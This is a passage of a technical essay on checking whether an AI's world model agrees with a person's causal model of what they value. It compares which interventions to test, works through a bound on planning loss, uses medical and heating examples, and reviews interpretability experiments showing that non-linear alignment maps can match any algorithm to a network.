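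The designer can instead accept a weaker abstraction and keep the person's variables. This loses little in the pixel and energy examples, where the designer only has to set both variables together. The designer can still hold U at 1 and compare L at 0, 1 and 2 to learn how the left column affects, say, what a viewer sees. The heating example is more worrying because the restriction applies to the AI's side. The heating is off in every test, but the AI may be able to switch it on.

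Xia and Bareinboim define a weaker form of abstraction that requires the models to agree only on particular quantities, so a coarse model can be an abstraction for some questions and not for others. This makes clear where the models agree, but somebody has to choose the quantities. Requiring agreement on the full set of interventions was supposed to avoid that choice.

For values, dropping contradictory settings and testing overlapping variables together seems the best of these options. It keeps the concepts the person cares about and doesn't require new beliefs about 255 kinds of villager.

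### Which settings are possible?

Whether "all possible settings" is still the same proposal depends on what "possible" means. If it means free of contradiction, most of the original argument still applies. The set doesn't depend on what anyone can do, so it includes relief without drowsiness even if no chemist could ever make such a drug. However, someone has to write down the constraints. This is easy for cholesterol, but people may disagree about whether someone can be happy without realising it, and each answer would give a different set of tests.

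If "possible" means physically possible, the proposal changes much more. Like the performable set, the set then depends on what some process could bring about, but that process needn't involve people. It would exclude the kind of intervention that Pearl defended, such as changing a tyre's pressure while its volume, temperature and quantity of air stay the same.

In the tyre example, a designer can treat the gas law as the equation for pressure or as a constraint. If it is the equation, setting the pressure replaces it, and the model can predict how the new pressure affects the ride. If it is a constraint, it still holds after the pressure is set, so the model has no solution unless the designer disconnects one of the other quantities.

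A similar choice arises for the person who believes that a patient in pain can't be well. If being free of pain is part of what she means by "well", her belief is a constraint, and a τ that labels a comforted patient in pain "well" misrepresents what she means. If her belief is a medical one, it belongs in an equation, and the AI may have learned that she is mistaken. Requiring the full set of interventions rules out the AI model in both cases, although the AI is wrong about what she values only in the first.

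## The interventions the AI's plans would bring about

An AI uses the transferred values to rank its plans. If none of its plans would ever block a medicine's effect, it seems not to matter whether the human model and the AI model agree about blocked relief. This suggests an allowed set that depends on the AI's abilities rather than on what people can do or imagine. It contains the human-level interventions to which the AI's available plans correspond:

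{ω(i) : i is a plan the AI could carry out}.

The set of interventions that the AI's plans would bring about can include changes that no person could make or think of, and it can leave out changes that everyone can easily imagine.

Nobody appears to have proposed this rule for human values, but the idea behind it is common in work on planning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) makes this idea precise. Many planners estimate a state's value, which here means expected reward, by adding the immediate reward to the estimated value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent for given sets of policies and value estimates if this calculation gives the same results in both.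 Adding policies or estimates can only reduce the number of models that are value equivalent to the environment, and if the sets include all policies and estimates, only a perfect model qualifies.

Grimm and colleagues prefer smaller sets because a learner with limited capacity shouldn't use it on details that planning doesn't need. They prove that a learner may miss a model that would have been exact for planning if it fits the observed transitions as closely as it can.

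In their setting, a model is compared with the real environment, so a perfect model passes whichever policies are in the set. If an AI's model is instead compared with a person's picture of the world, it can be accurate and still fail on any plan that the person is wrong about.

### How much a bad ranking can cost

The main advantage of the plan-induced set is that agreement on it limits how badly the AI can choose. Suppose the utility u lies between 0 and 1. For each plan i, the AI model gives a probability distribution over outcomes, which τ translates into human-level states. The human model gives its own distribution for ω(i). Suppose these two distributions are within ε in total variation for every plan, meaning that they differ by at most ε in the probability of any event.

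The expected utility of plan i is E_L(i) according to the AI model and E_H(i) according to the human model. These also differ by at most ε. Expected utility equals the probability that u exceeds a threshold t chosen at random between 0 and 1. For each t, the two models' probabilities that u exceeds t differ by at most ε, so their averages over t do too.

Now let a be the plan that the AI model ranks highest and b the plan that the human model ranks highest. Then

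E_H(b) ≤ E_L(b) + ε ≤ E_L(a) + ε ≤ E_H(a) + 2ε.

The middle step holds because the AI model ranks a at least as high as b. The human model therefore scores the AI's choice at most 2ε below the best available plan. Suppose ε is 0.05, and the human model scores one plan at 0.70 and another at 0.61, while the AI model scores them at 0.65 and 0.66. The AI picks the second plan, which is 0.09 worse in the human model, within the limit of 0.10. If the human model scores one plan more than 2ε above every other, the AI picks that plan too.

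Bounds of this kind exist for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) treats each action as an intervention on a causal model and measures an abstraction's error only over the available actions. It uses Wasserstein distance, which also reflects how far apart the rewards are, and adds a term for rewards that change in translation. That term is zero here because both scores use the same u. The paper shows that the best action stays the best after translation if the total error is at most half the smallest gap between the best action and any worse one.

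Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025) apply a similar limit in *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*. Their task is to choose which community to lock down during an epidemic. They first test large groups of communities in a coarse simulator that takes little compute, and discard any group that falls behind the best by more than twice the total error. They then compare the remaining communities in a detailed simulator. They admit that the total error may be unknown in practice, and a designer relying on the 2ε bound for human values would have the same problem.

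No bound applies to plans outside the set, so the two models' scores for them can differ by as much as 1. It doesn't help much if such plans are rare, because the AI chooses whichever plan scores highest.

### Pain relief without a blocker

Suppose an AI can give or withhold the medicine from the earlier example and can also relieve pain directly, say with a nerve block, but cannot stop the medicine from working. Its plan-induced set therefore includes B←1 but not B←0, and two of the 64 candidate models remain. The table gives their scores for a patient who wouldn't otherwise get the medicine.

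| Plan | W = B | W = A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Give the medicine | 1 | 1 |
| Relieve the pain directly | 1 | 1 |
| Give the medicine and block its effect (not available) | 0 | 1 |

The two models rank the available plans the same way. If the medicine does comfort patients in pain, W = A or B is accurate, but the full set of interventions still rules it out. With the plan-induced set, the AI can keep this model, and none of its choices become worse by the human model's standard. Once the AI gains a drug that blocks relief, the two models differ by the whole range of u on the new plan, so the designer has to add B←0 to the plan-induced set.

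The rule helps less when the person is wrong about something the AI can do, because the test on B←1 rejects the model W = A even when it is accurate. The 2ε bound limits the loss calculated with the human model, and the person might score the actual result quite differently.

### Weighting the plans

A designer may not want to treat every plan as equally important. Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions*, learn τ from samples of what happens under various interventions, without knowing either model's equations. They define the abstraction error as an average:

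e(τ) = Σᵢ q(i) · D(i),

where D(i) measures how far apart the two outcome distributions are under intervention i, and the weights q(i) add up to 1. They weight all interventions equally by default but let the modeller give more weight to those of particular interest. A designer could give more weight to plans that the AI is likely to use.

The average gap between two models can be small even when the AI's chosen plan leads to a large loss. Suppose an AI has 1,000 equally weighted plans for the elderly man in pain, and one of them is permanent sedation. The two models agree exactly on the other 999, the best of which scores 0.60. The human model scores sedation at 0.05, but the AI model, with the τ that wrongly maps resting quietly to relief, scores it at 0.95. The average gap in expected utility is 0.9/1,000, or 0.0009. Someone who used this figure as ε would expect to lose at most 0.0018.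 But the AI chooses permanent sedation, which the human model scores 0.55 below the best plan, so the loss is about 300 times as large.

The designer could instead weight each plan by how likely the AI is to choose it. Sedation would then get all the weight, and the average gap would be 0.9. But if the designer corrected τ for sedation, the AI would choose another plan, perhaps the next one its model overrates, and the weights would be out of date.

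Beckers and colleagues offer a better compromise in their probabilistic definitions, which average over contexts but take the worst case over interventions. This suits a planner, because the AI chooses its plan but not its circumstances. They also define a version that measures only the probability of an error above a chosen size, which would suit a person who cares mostly about avoiding disasters.

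### What a capable AI must already know

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied which interventions an agent's model must get right for the agent to perform well. In their setting, an agent observes part of its environment and makes a decision, and its utility depends on both the decision and the environment. An intervention then changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable at some value or shifting it by a constant, and the agent knows what has changed. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy.

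"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" proves that if an agent chooses optimally under every mixture of local interventions, then in almost all environments its decisions reveal the full causal graph and the joint probabilities of the variables that influence its utility. The proof varies the proportions of the mixture and finds where the best decision switches. If the agent has a small regret, its decisions reveal an approximate model, which may lack some weak causal links and has errors roughly proportional to the regret.

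The blog post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the intuition that an agent that keeps its utility high despite disturbances must know how the direct causes of utility work, what affects those causes, and so on back through the chain.

The original theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that its utility depends on, as when a doctor only assesses a patient's risk. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment, which include almost any AI that carries out plans.

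These results give a designer some reason to expect that an AI that copes well with change has an accurate model. But the model only has to be accurate about what causes the AI's utility, whatever that utility is. If τ labels treated patients "well", the AI must understand what leads to treatment, but the theorem doesn't require it to know anything about pain. The theorem is also about how well the AI's model matches the world, so it can't show that the AI and the person agree.

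Richens and Everitt also consider only changes that come from outside the agent, and the plan-induced set leaves these out. Suppose the AI still can't block relief, but another doctor has given the patient a drug that blocks it. The patient has taken the medicine and is still in pain. With W = B, the AI sees that a nerve block would make the patient well. With W = A or B, it considers the patient well already and does nothing. The two models rank the AI's plans differently, even though none of those plans brings about B←0. A designer therefore has to test each plan together with the changes that other people and events might cause, and the resulting set can be much larger than the set of interventions the AI's plans bring about.

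Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that pursue goals with several steps. Let P be the probability that an action takes the world from one given state to another. If an agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, then its policy determines P to within

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

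For an agent that handles 101 steps and succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.1 when the true probability P is 0.5. When P is 0.001, the error can be about 0.006, six times P, so a competent agent need not have learned that an action kills one patient in a thousand. The paper also shows that agents pursuing only immediate goals need no world model.

An agent can also be skilled at reaching new goals without knowing which of two variables causes the other, if both change in the same step. For example, an AI could be very good at making patients comfortable without its behaviour revealing whether its model treats relief as the cause of wellbeing or the reverse. The 2025 proof covers only worlds that the agent observes completely. A successor, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), takes up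 the harder case of worlds that the agent observes only partially.

### Listing the plans

To test the plan-induced set, a designer needs to know which plans the AI has. With 20 actions and 10 steps, there are 20¹⁰ sequences, or about 10 trillion. Grimm and colleagues show that if there are finitely many actions, planners can test a set with as many policies as there are actions instead of testing every policy. This works as long as, for every state and action, at least one policy in the set always takes that action in that state. A designer could similarly compare the two models one step at a time, from every state.

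The human model would then have to predict what happens after each step, including in states that only an unusual plan would reach. Small errors also add up. If the distributions differ by up to 0.001 at each step, they can differ by up to 0.1 after 100 steps, which raises the 2ε bound on the loss to 0.2.

The designer also needs to know what each action does. Richens and colleagues' algorithm can extract this information from an agent's behaviour. It gives the agent a choice between two goals and infers from its first action which is easier to reach. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, a simplified version recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even when the agent failed completely at some goals. But a hospital has far more states, and the algorithm doesn't translate them into human terms.

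New abilities enlarge this set, as they do the performable set, but an AI can also plan to acquire new abilities. If one of its plans is to develop a drug and then use it, the set must include the drug's effects before the drug exists. The person may have no idea what those effects would be, and the AI's prediction may be the only one available.

It may be more practical to decide which plans to test and then let the AI choose only from those. The 2ε bound holds for the tested plans whatever else the AI could do. However, the AI can't use a better plan that wasn't tested, and the restriction works only as well as the AI understands its own actions. An AI that thinks it is only warming a patient's skin may also be relieving pain, which would be an intervention that nobody tested.

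### When the map under test translates the plans

The list of human-level interventions also depends on the translation the designer is checking. In the example of the painkiller that causes drowsiness, a bad τ maps a state to "the patient has relief" exactly when the patient is resting quietly. If the AI can give a sedative, this plan translates as "make the patient drowsy" under the rule by which τ determines ω. The person expects drowsiness without relief, but the translated outcome from the AI's model includes relief, so the test exposes the bad τ.

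Now suppose the AI has no sedative but can give a muscle relaxant that leaves the patient awake, in pain and unable to move. In the AI model, this sets "resting quietly" to 1 and changes nothing else. The bad τ translates the plan as "relieve the pain". The human model and the translated AI model then both predict relief in every context, so ε is zero and the AI counts the paralysed patient as a success. The 2ε bound still holds, but the human model has scored a different plan from the one the AI carries out.

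A more extreme case adapts an example in which Zennaro and colleagues swap the labels of both a treatment and its outcome. In the medicine model, let τ exchange 0 and 1 for all three variables. An AI with the equations B = A and W = B then passes the test on all 27 interventions. The AI withholds the medicine, and τ translates this as the patient having taken it, having no pain and being well. Zennaro and colleagues think such symmetry is unlikely in real systems. In this case, the designer could prevent the swap by requiring τ to translate giving the medicine as giving the medicine.

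The muscle relaxant is harder to rule out, because the bad τ translates giving the painkiller correctly. The designer could describe the relaxant to the person and ask which variables in the human model it would set. Anyone who understood the description would say that the relaxant doesn't relieve pain, and the AI model would then fail. But then τ no longer translates the plans, and someone has to decide separately, for each concrete action the AI might take, whether it counts as relieving pain.

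## Which concrete changes count as one human-level intervention

A tablet, a nerve block and a general anaesthetic can all relieve a patient's pain, but their other effects differ. Each is a realisation of the same human-level intervention, meaning a concrete low-level change that brings it about. A designer who puts "relieve the pain" in the allowed set therefore also has to choose which realisations count.

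All four proposals for the allowed set require a choice about which concrete changes count as one human-level intervention. People can perform most interventions in more than one way, and someone who imagines relief usually leaves open how it came about. The full set contains "set relief to 1" but doesn't specify how to do so. The plan-induced set starts from concrete plans, but ω can map two plans to the same human-level intervention, and the human model then predicts the same outcome for both.

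The choice of concrete change is often harmless. Jørgensen and colleagues mention cataract surgery, which different doctors perform at different times with slightly different equipment. But some ways of carrying out the same intervention have opposite effects.

### Raising total cholesterol

Jørgensen and colleagues work through an example that they credit to Spirtes and Scheines, who discussed it in 2004. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. The numbers are stylised. LDL and HDL are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and heart disease is a score with mean

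2 · LDL − HDL.

A coarse model has only two variables, total cholesterol and heart disease, with an arrow from the first to the second. Fitted to observational data, it predicts that raising mean total cholesterol by 1 raises mean heart disease by 0.5, because LDL and HDL vary equally and people whose total is 1 above average have, on average, an extra 0.5 of each. The actual effect depends on how someone raises the total. The last two rows of the table extend the example to changes that raise one component and lower the other.

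| Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in total cholesterol | Change in mean heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| +2 | −1 | +1 | +5 |
| −1 | +2 | +1 | −4 |

If LDL accounts for a share p of a 1-unit rise in total cholesterol, mean heart disease changes by 3p − 1, which equals 0.5 only for an equal split. The share can be negative or greater than 1, so the effect of "raise total cholesterol by 1" can be any number. Janzing and Garrido Mejia make the same point about averages, and believe that everyday causal claims often involve coarse variables of this kind.

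The prediction of 0.5 also depends on how the population varies. If LDL had a variance of 4 instead of 1, the same fitting procedure would give 1.4, even though both kinds of cholesterol would affect the heart as before.

As in the example of kinetic and potential energy, letting τ determine ω doesn't remove the ambiguity. Setting LDL to 1 and HDL to 0 translates as "set total cholesterol to 1", and so does setting LDL to 0 and HDL to 1, but mean heart disease is 2 in the first case and −1 in the second.

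Reversing the arrow, so that heart disease causes total cholesterol, doesn't work either if raising LDL counts as an intervention on heart disease. In the reversed model, raising mean heart disease by 1 raises mean total cholesterol by 1/6. But raising mean LDL by 0.5 raises mean heart disease by 1 and mean total cholesterol by 0.5.

Adding variables into a total causes no problem when they have the same effects. Beckers and Halpern say that grouping variables makes sense only if they "work the same way" under the allowed interventions, and Rubenstein and colleagues prove that in one class of models, averages of detailed variables form an exact coarse model. Happiness is probably not a total of this kind. A friend may become happier because she has met people she likes or because she has stopped minding being alone, and these two changes have opposite effects on how often she sees others.

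### When the model decides what counts as a test

Jørgensen and colleagues separate four things that discussions of causal models often run together:

- the actions available in the world, each of which produces a probability distribution over detailed measurements;
- a representation, which computes coarse quantities such as total cholesterol from those measurements;
- a causal model of the coarse quantities;
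- an interpretation, which specifies which actions count as which of the model's interventions.

The world itself is not assumed to be a causal model. Without an interpretation that links a new diet to "raise total cholesterol", the coarse cholesterol model makes no prediction about the diet.

Sofia's rule counts an action as an intervention exactly when it has the predicted effects, which has been called a circular interpretation. Under this rule, an action raises total cholesterol alone only if the relation between total cholesterol and heart disease stays as it was in the observational data. Splitting the rise equally between LDL and HDL meets this condition. Raising only LDL changes the relation, so the rule classifies it as an intervention on both total cholesterol and heart disease. No experiment can therefore refute the prediction of 0.5.

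This rule follows from their four requirements. Suppose an interpretation counts some action as "set B to 5". Interventions may not create new dependencies, so the model must contain some intervention, perhaps on several variables at once, that predicts exactly what the action did. If that intervention is added to the list, the action counts as an instance of it, because the two behave alike. The action also still counts as "set B to 5", because additions to the list may not change how existing entries apply. But an action may not count as two interventions with different predictions, so "set B to 5" must also predict exactly what the action did.

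### Perfect, single and simple interventions

Jørgensen and colleagues describe several ways out, each of which gives up at least one of the four requirements.

Under the interpretation called Intₚ, only "perfect" interventions count, which set a variable without regard to its usual causes. An action counts as one if it gives the chosen variables the intended distribution, creates no new dependencies, and leaves every other variable still dependent on its direct causes or, if it has none, with its old distribution. Raising LDL by 1 shifts total cholesterol as intended, and heart disease still depends on the total, so the action counts. Mean heart disease then rises by 2 instead of 0.5, so the model fails. The experimenters could discover this failure without knowing that cholesterol has two components.

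Intₛ counts an action as an intervention on a variable whenever the action changes that variable in the specified way, even if it also changes other variables. The cholesterol model fails under this interpretation too, whichever way its arrow points. Both interpretations make models testable, but when many actions are available, they can rule out every model of a sensible set of variables.

A thought experiment about smoking shows that Intₛ counts too many concrete changes as the same intervention. A person who gets little exercise wants to know how smoking a pack of cigarettes over a week would affect his heart. Researchers pay similar people to smoke that much, but the participants also begin a rigorous exercise programme to offset the damage. Under Intₛ, this still counts as the intervention on smoking. Requiring that nothing but smoking change would also rule out ordinary smoking, because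 smokers take breaks and carry lighters. A more natural objection is that exercising isn't part of the simplest way to take up smoking.

Of the actions that Intₛ allows for an intervention, Intₖ keeps only those with the lowest complexity. The measure of complexity has to come from outside the model. If it were defined by the model, for example as the number of model variables that an action changes, the interpretation would again be circular.

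Whether a model is valid can depend on the choice of measure. In Jørgensen and colleagues' example, a person can walk to any of six positions. Positions 1, 2 and 3 are on the left, and 4, 5 and 6 are on the right. The reward is +1 at positions 1, 3 and 5, and −1 at positions 2, 4 and 6. An observer who has watched people choose positions at random could form a coarse model in which the side causes the reward, with a two-thirds chance of +1 on the left and a one-third chance on the right.

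| Measure of complexity | Simplest way to go left | Reward on the left | Simplest way to go right | Reward on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How specific the choice of position is | Pick a left position at random | +1 with probability 2/3 | Pick a right position at random | +1 with probability 1/3 |
| How many steps the walk takes | Go to position 2 | always −1 | Go to position 5 | always +1 |

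The coarse model is valid with the first measure but not with the second, because positions 2 and 5 take two steps to reach and the others take three. The coarse model gives an average reward of 1/3 on the left and −1/3 on the right, so a person who relied on it would ask for the left. But a robot that took the shortest walk would get −1 every time on the left and +1 on the right.

No action in this example changes the rule that links position to reward, yet the relation between side and reward changes with the action. Jørgensen and colleagues identify this as a case of what Zhu and colleagues (2024) called macro-confounding. In ordinary confounding, a hidden common cause links two variables. Here the common cause is the position, which determines both the side and the reward but which the coarse model omits.

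### An infinite regress

Jørgensen and colleagues also object to causal abstraction itself. Someone can apply the map ω to an action in the world only if they already know which low-level intervention the action carries out. If a more detailed model is needed to determine this, the same question arises for that model. They conclude that causal abstraction needs an explicit interpretation at some level to stop the regress.

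They make an exception for artificial neural networks. A network is built as a causal model whose graph is its own wiring, so it is clear what setting a neuron's activation means. In transferring values, the exception covers changes a designer makes inside the AI, but not what the AI does in a hospital. Setting the activation that represents a patient's pain is unambiguous, but it is still an open question whether giving a sedative counts as relieving the pain.

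Passing the test for τ-abstraction also doesn't guarantee that a coarse model predicts the effects of actions correctly. Their counterexample has one detailed variable with four equally likely values, which a coarse model describes with two independent yes-or-no variables. We can interpret the four values as treatments, and the coarse variables as whether the patient is free of pain and whether she is awake. The only allowed interventions are choices of treatment, and each translates to setting both coarse variables, so the coarse model is a τ-abstraction. It predicts a 50% chance of relief if doctors keep the patient awake. But doctors can keep her awake only by choosing a particular treatment, which either relieves her pain or doesn't, so the prediction is wrong if choosing that treatment counts as "keep her awake".

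### Strict agreement

A designer can require the human model to be right about every concrete change that realises a human-level intervention. Beckers and colleagues describe a 2016 climate study by Chalupka and colleagues that set this standard for a coarse model of El Niño. Each coarse wind state had to have a well-defined effect on sea temperature, no matter which detailed pattern of winds was used to bring it about. The model the study learned met this standard only approximately.

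*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems (2015)* builds coarse variables that meet the requirement by grouping causally equivalent detailed states. For cholesterol and heart disease, this would replace total cholesterol with 2 · LDL − HDL. That variable is right for predicting heart disease, but it isn't total cholesterol, and a different disease might need a different formula. If the same procedure were applied to a person's concept of happiness, they might not recognise the result as happiness.

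Another way to guarantee agreement is to disallow interventions on the total. *From Local to Cluster (2026)* defines an intervention on a group of variables as an intervention on all of its members, not on a single aggregate. An intervention on cholesterol then has to specify LDL and HDL separately, which removes the ambiguity. But the human model was supposed to represent what people believe, and many people have no beliefs about the separate effects of LDL and HDL.

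### Customary routes

Beckers and colleagues observe that the point of an abstraction is often to exclude rare cases. Someone who sets a room to 70°F (21°C) isn't thinking of superheating one corner and freezing the rest so that the average is 70°F. A designer could likewise count only the simplest or most usual ways of carrying out an intervention.

This is how people usually understand each other, and it keeps many useful concepts that strict agreement would reject. But it relies on a shared sense of what is customary, and Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that an AI has one. In their example, a language model proposes an experiment, a human scientist carries it out, and the model then judges whether a theory has failed. Scientists may share unwritten rules about what it means to "intervene on B only", but there is less reason to expect the model to share them. People may lack such rules too.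 For example, developers can use several training procedures to try to make a language model more honest, and people have no common intuition about whether these are the same intervention.

An AI may also differ from a person in what it finds simple. The simplest way for a person to warm a room is to turn on the heating, but an AI that controls forty small heaters and pays for the electricity may find it simplest to run only the heater nearest the thermometer.

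### Averages

Beckers and colleagues propose a compromise based on what they call an intervention distribution. For each high-level intervention j, it gives the probability q(i | j) that someone carries out j by means of the low-level change i. A heater with a fan, for instance, makes an even temperature much more likely than one hot corner. With P(c) for the probability of a context and d for the distance between two human-level states, the error is the largest value, over all j, of

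Σ꜀ P(c) Σᵢ q(i | j) · d(τ(L(c, i)), H(κ(c), j)),

for the context map κ that makes this largest value smallest.

Opposite errors don't cancel under the paper's definition, because it averages the distance between each prediction and the actual effect. Suppose people raise total cholesterol through LDL half the time and through HDL the other half. The average effect on heart disease is 0.5, as the coarse model predicts, but each prediction is off by 1.5, so the average distance is 1.5. A caption in the paper instead describes the measure as the distance between two expectations, which would make the error 0. The definition is safer for values, because a patient whose heart disease gets worse gains nothing from an opposite error about someone else.

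The average error depends on where the probabilities for the different ways of making a change come from. Suppose people lower their total cholesterol by lowering LDL nine times out of ten and HDL the other time. A human model that predicts a fall of 2 in heart disease for each unit of total cholesterol lowered then has an average error of only 0.3. If an AI always lowered HDL instead, heart disease would rise by 1 per unit, so the prediction would be off by 3. The designer could use the AI's own probabilities, but these change whenever the AI finds an easier way to lower total cholesterol.

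Taking the probabilities from observation, by recording what mixture of LDL and HDL usually makes up each total, can make the total appear to affect the outcome when it does not. *Lost in Aggregation (2026)* explains that this would happen if LDL and HDL had no effect on the outcome but shared a hidden cause with it.

Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, doubts that such probabilities always exist. An intervention that raises total cholesterol, without specifying how, could be any one of many specific changes. Beckers reports that Pearl found in 2017 that giving such either-or interventions precise probabilities requires ad hoc assumptions. Beckers adds that nobody has decided how the meanings of concepts such as "civil war" and "being grateful" relate to a microscopic description of the world. If so, there may be no stable τ for gratitude, let alone a list of its realisations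 with a probability for each.

### A warm room and a cold bed

All three rules can fail on the same case, adapted from the example of the unevenly heated room. An elderly man lies in bed in one half of a room. His daughter's model has two variables, the room's average temperature (T) and whether her father is warm (W). She believes he is warm if T is at least 20°C, and she values his warmth.

The AI model is more detailed. It represents the temperature around the bed, the temperature in the other half of the room, whether the man is warm, and whether a thermostat that averages the two temperatures reads at least 20. The model is accurate, and in it the man is warm if the temperature around the bed is at least 20. Both candidate state maps compute T correctly, but the good one takes W from whether the man is warm, while the bad one takes it from whether the thermostat reads at least 20.

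With the ordinary heating, a fan spreads the air and both halves have the same temperature, so both maps agree with the daughter's model. But the AI can also heat the empty half to 32 degrees and leave the bed at 10. The average is 21, so this also translates as "set T to 21", and the daughter's model predicts that her father is warm. The bad map gives the same answer, but the good map shows that he is cold.

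| Rule for realisations | Good map | Bad map |
|---|---|---|
| Every realisation must agree | fails | passes |
| Only the customary one counts | passes | passes |
| Average, with a 1% weight on uneven heating | error of 0.01 | error of 0 |

The customary rule tests only the ways people heat a room. It doesn't test the AI's way, so one map passes even though it would let the AI leave the father in the cold. Adding a test of the AI's way makes the result worse. The daughter's model is wrong about uneven heating, so requiring strict agreement with it rules out the map that correctly represents her father's condition, and averaging ranks that map slightly below the faulty one.

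The daughter knows what she wants, and if someone described the plan to her, she would say at once that her father would be cold. But her model has no variable for where the heat is. Once the designer replaces T with the two separate temperatures and records her answers, the good map passes on both routes and the bad one fails on the AI's route. This is like replacing total cholesterol with LDL and HDL, but the designer has to split variables only where the AI's routes differ from the customary ones, and someone still has to notice the difference.

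A designer who can't do that could require the AI to use only customary routes. Testing only those routes would then be enough, provided the AI and the designer agree on which ones they are. But the restriction would rule out some good ideas, such as leaving the room at 15 degrees and giving the man a heated blanket.

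## What tests on neural networks show about restricted sets

The closest experimental evidence comes from attempts to show that a neural network implements a simple algorithm. These experiments pose a similar problem, with the algorithm in place of the human model and the network in place of the AI model. The experimenters have to choose a translation between the two and a set of interventions to test. However, they were not studying the transfer of values, and they can set any neuron they like, while nobody can set a friend's happiness. The experiments also concern small tasks, such as adding two-digit numbers, and none of the algorithms is a person's picture of the world.

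### Swapping values between inputs

In one common task, a network receives four items and has to answer yes if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. An algorithm for this could first work out P, whether the first pair matches, and Q, whether the last pair matches, and then answer yes if P and Q are the same. To find out whether the network has anything that plays the role of P, researchers use interchange interventions, which replace an internal value of the network with the value it takes on another input:

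1. Choose a base input, such as (apple, apple, pear, plum), for which P is yes, Q is no and the answer is no.
2. Choose a source input for which P is no, such as (fig, lime, pear, pear).
3. Use the algorithm to predict the answer for the base input if P came from the source. P and Q would both be no, so the answer would be yes.
4. Run the network on the source input and record the activations of the neurons that supposedly hold P.
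5. Run the network on the base input, replace those neurons' activations with the recorded ones, and see whether the network answers yes.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network gives the predicted answer. On a yes-or-no task like this one, guessing would score about 50%.

A network may spread P over many neurons that also hold other things. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search to look for P in combinations of neurons. An invertible function called an alignment map converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, and the researchers reserve some of these for P. They swap only those coordinates between the two inputs, convert the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network. Training then adjusts the alignment map, but not the network, until the network's answers match the algorithm's predictions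 as often as possible. The researchers then measure the accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

The method therefore searches for a translation that passes the tests, rather than fixing one in advance. If the translation it finds is bad, only the new inputs can show this.

### Values that some input produces

An interchange intervention can only insert a value that the network computes on some input, possibly after other interventions of the same kind. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call such interventions input-restricted and say that practitioners typically test with them. This test is weaker than strong abstraction, which also requires agreement on values that no input produces.

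In the matching task, P can be yes or no, and some input produces each value, so the experimenters can test every setting of P and Q. The restriction is on the realisations, because the coordinates for P could hold any real number, but the experimenters try only the numbers that actual inputs produce. In other tasks, the algorithm's variables may be restricted too. For example, if no input made P and Q differ, swapping P between two inputs could not make them differ either.

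### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter and colleagues proved that the input-restricted test is empty if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible answer.
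- The network has enough neurons and layers, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Without an intervention in a layer, only countably many activation patterns can arise there, so the map can encode the whole pattern in every coordinate. The coordinate reserved for P then identifies the pattern, which determines P whether or not the network uses P.

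When an experimenter swaps that coordinate, the result is usually a combination that no input produces. The alignment map has to convert this combination back into activations, and the proof can use any unused pattern that makes the later layers give the answer the algorithm predicts. Such a pattern is always available, because there are uncountably many of them and only countably many combinations. The map therefore works like a lookup table that already contains the right answer to every test.

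The proof works mainly because the map is unrestricted, so a destination can be chosen separately for each combination. A linear map couldn't do this, because once its outputs for enough patterns are fixed, addition and scaling determine its outputs for all the others.

The input-restricted test keeps the number of combinations countable. If experimenters could set each coordinate to any real number, there would be uncountably many combinations and this step of the proof would fail. A map with so much freedom might still pass the wider test by some other construction, so that test isn't necessarily safe.

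The same trick would be a serious problem in a state map τ, because a lookup table from AI states to human-model states could give the right score u(τ(s)) in every tested case and an arbitrary score everywhere else. This is another reason to fix the translation before testing.

### Perfect scores for untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments, because a proof that a map exists doesn't mean that training will find it. They trained a small network on the matching task, with a list of four numbers in place of each item, until it answered more than 99% of inputs correctly. With linear maps, the accuracy for the algorithm with P and Q fell substantially in the third layer. With a flexible non-linear map, it was close to perfect in every layer. A researcher who used linear maps would conclude that P and Q are easier to find in the earlier layers, but that pattern disappears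 with the non-linear map.

With the most complex map, accuracy was over 80% even in untrained networks with random weights. The map succeeded even though the inputs in this task are real numbers, which don't strictly meet the theorem's condition that inputs be countable.

The other task was closer to ordinary language. Given a text such as "Ann and Bob found a coin. Bob gave it to", the network has to continue with "Ann". The algorithm's one internal variable records whether the giver was named first or second. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a suite of language models that includes saved copies from different stages of training. Only the two larger models they used, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, had learned the task by the end of training.

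Non-linear maps nevertheless reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. In the largest model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, the most complex map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, while a linear map came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained. The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because they don't solve the task, so the test can evidently also fail when the theorem's assumptions aren't met.

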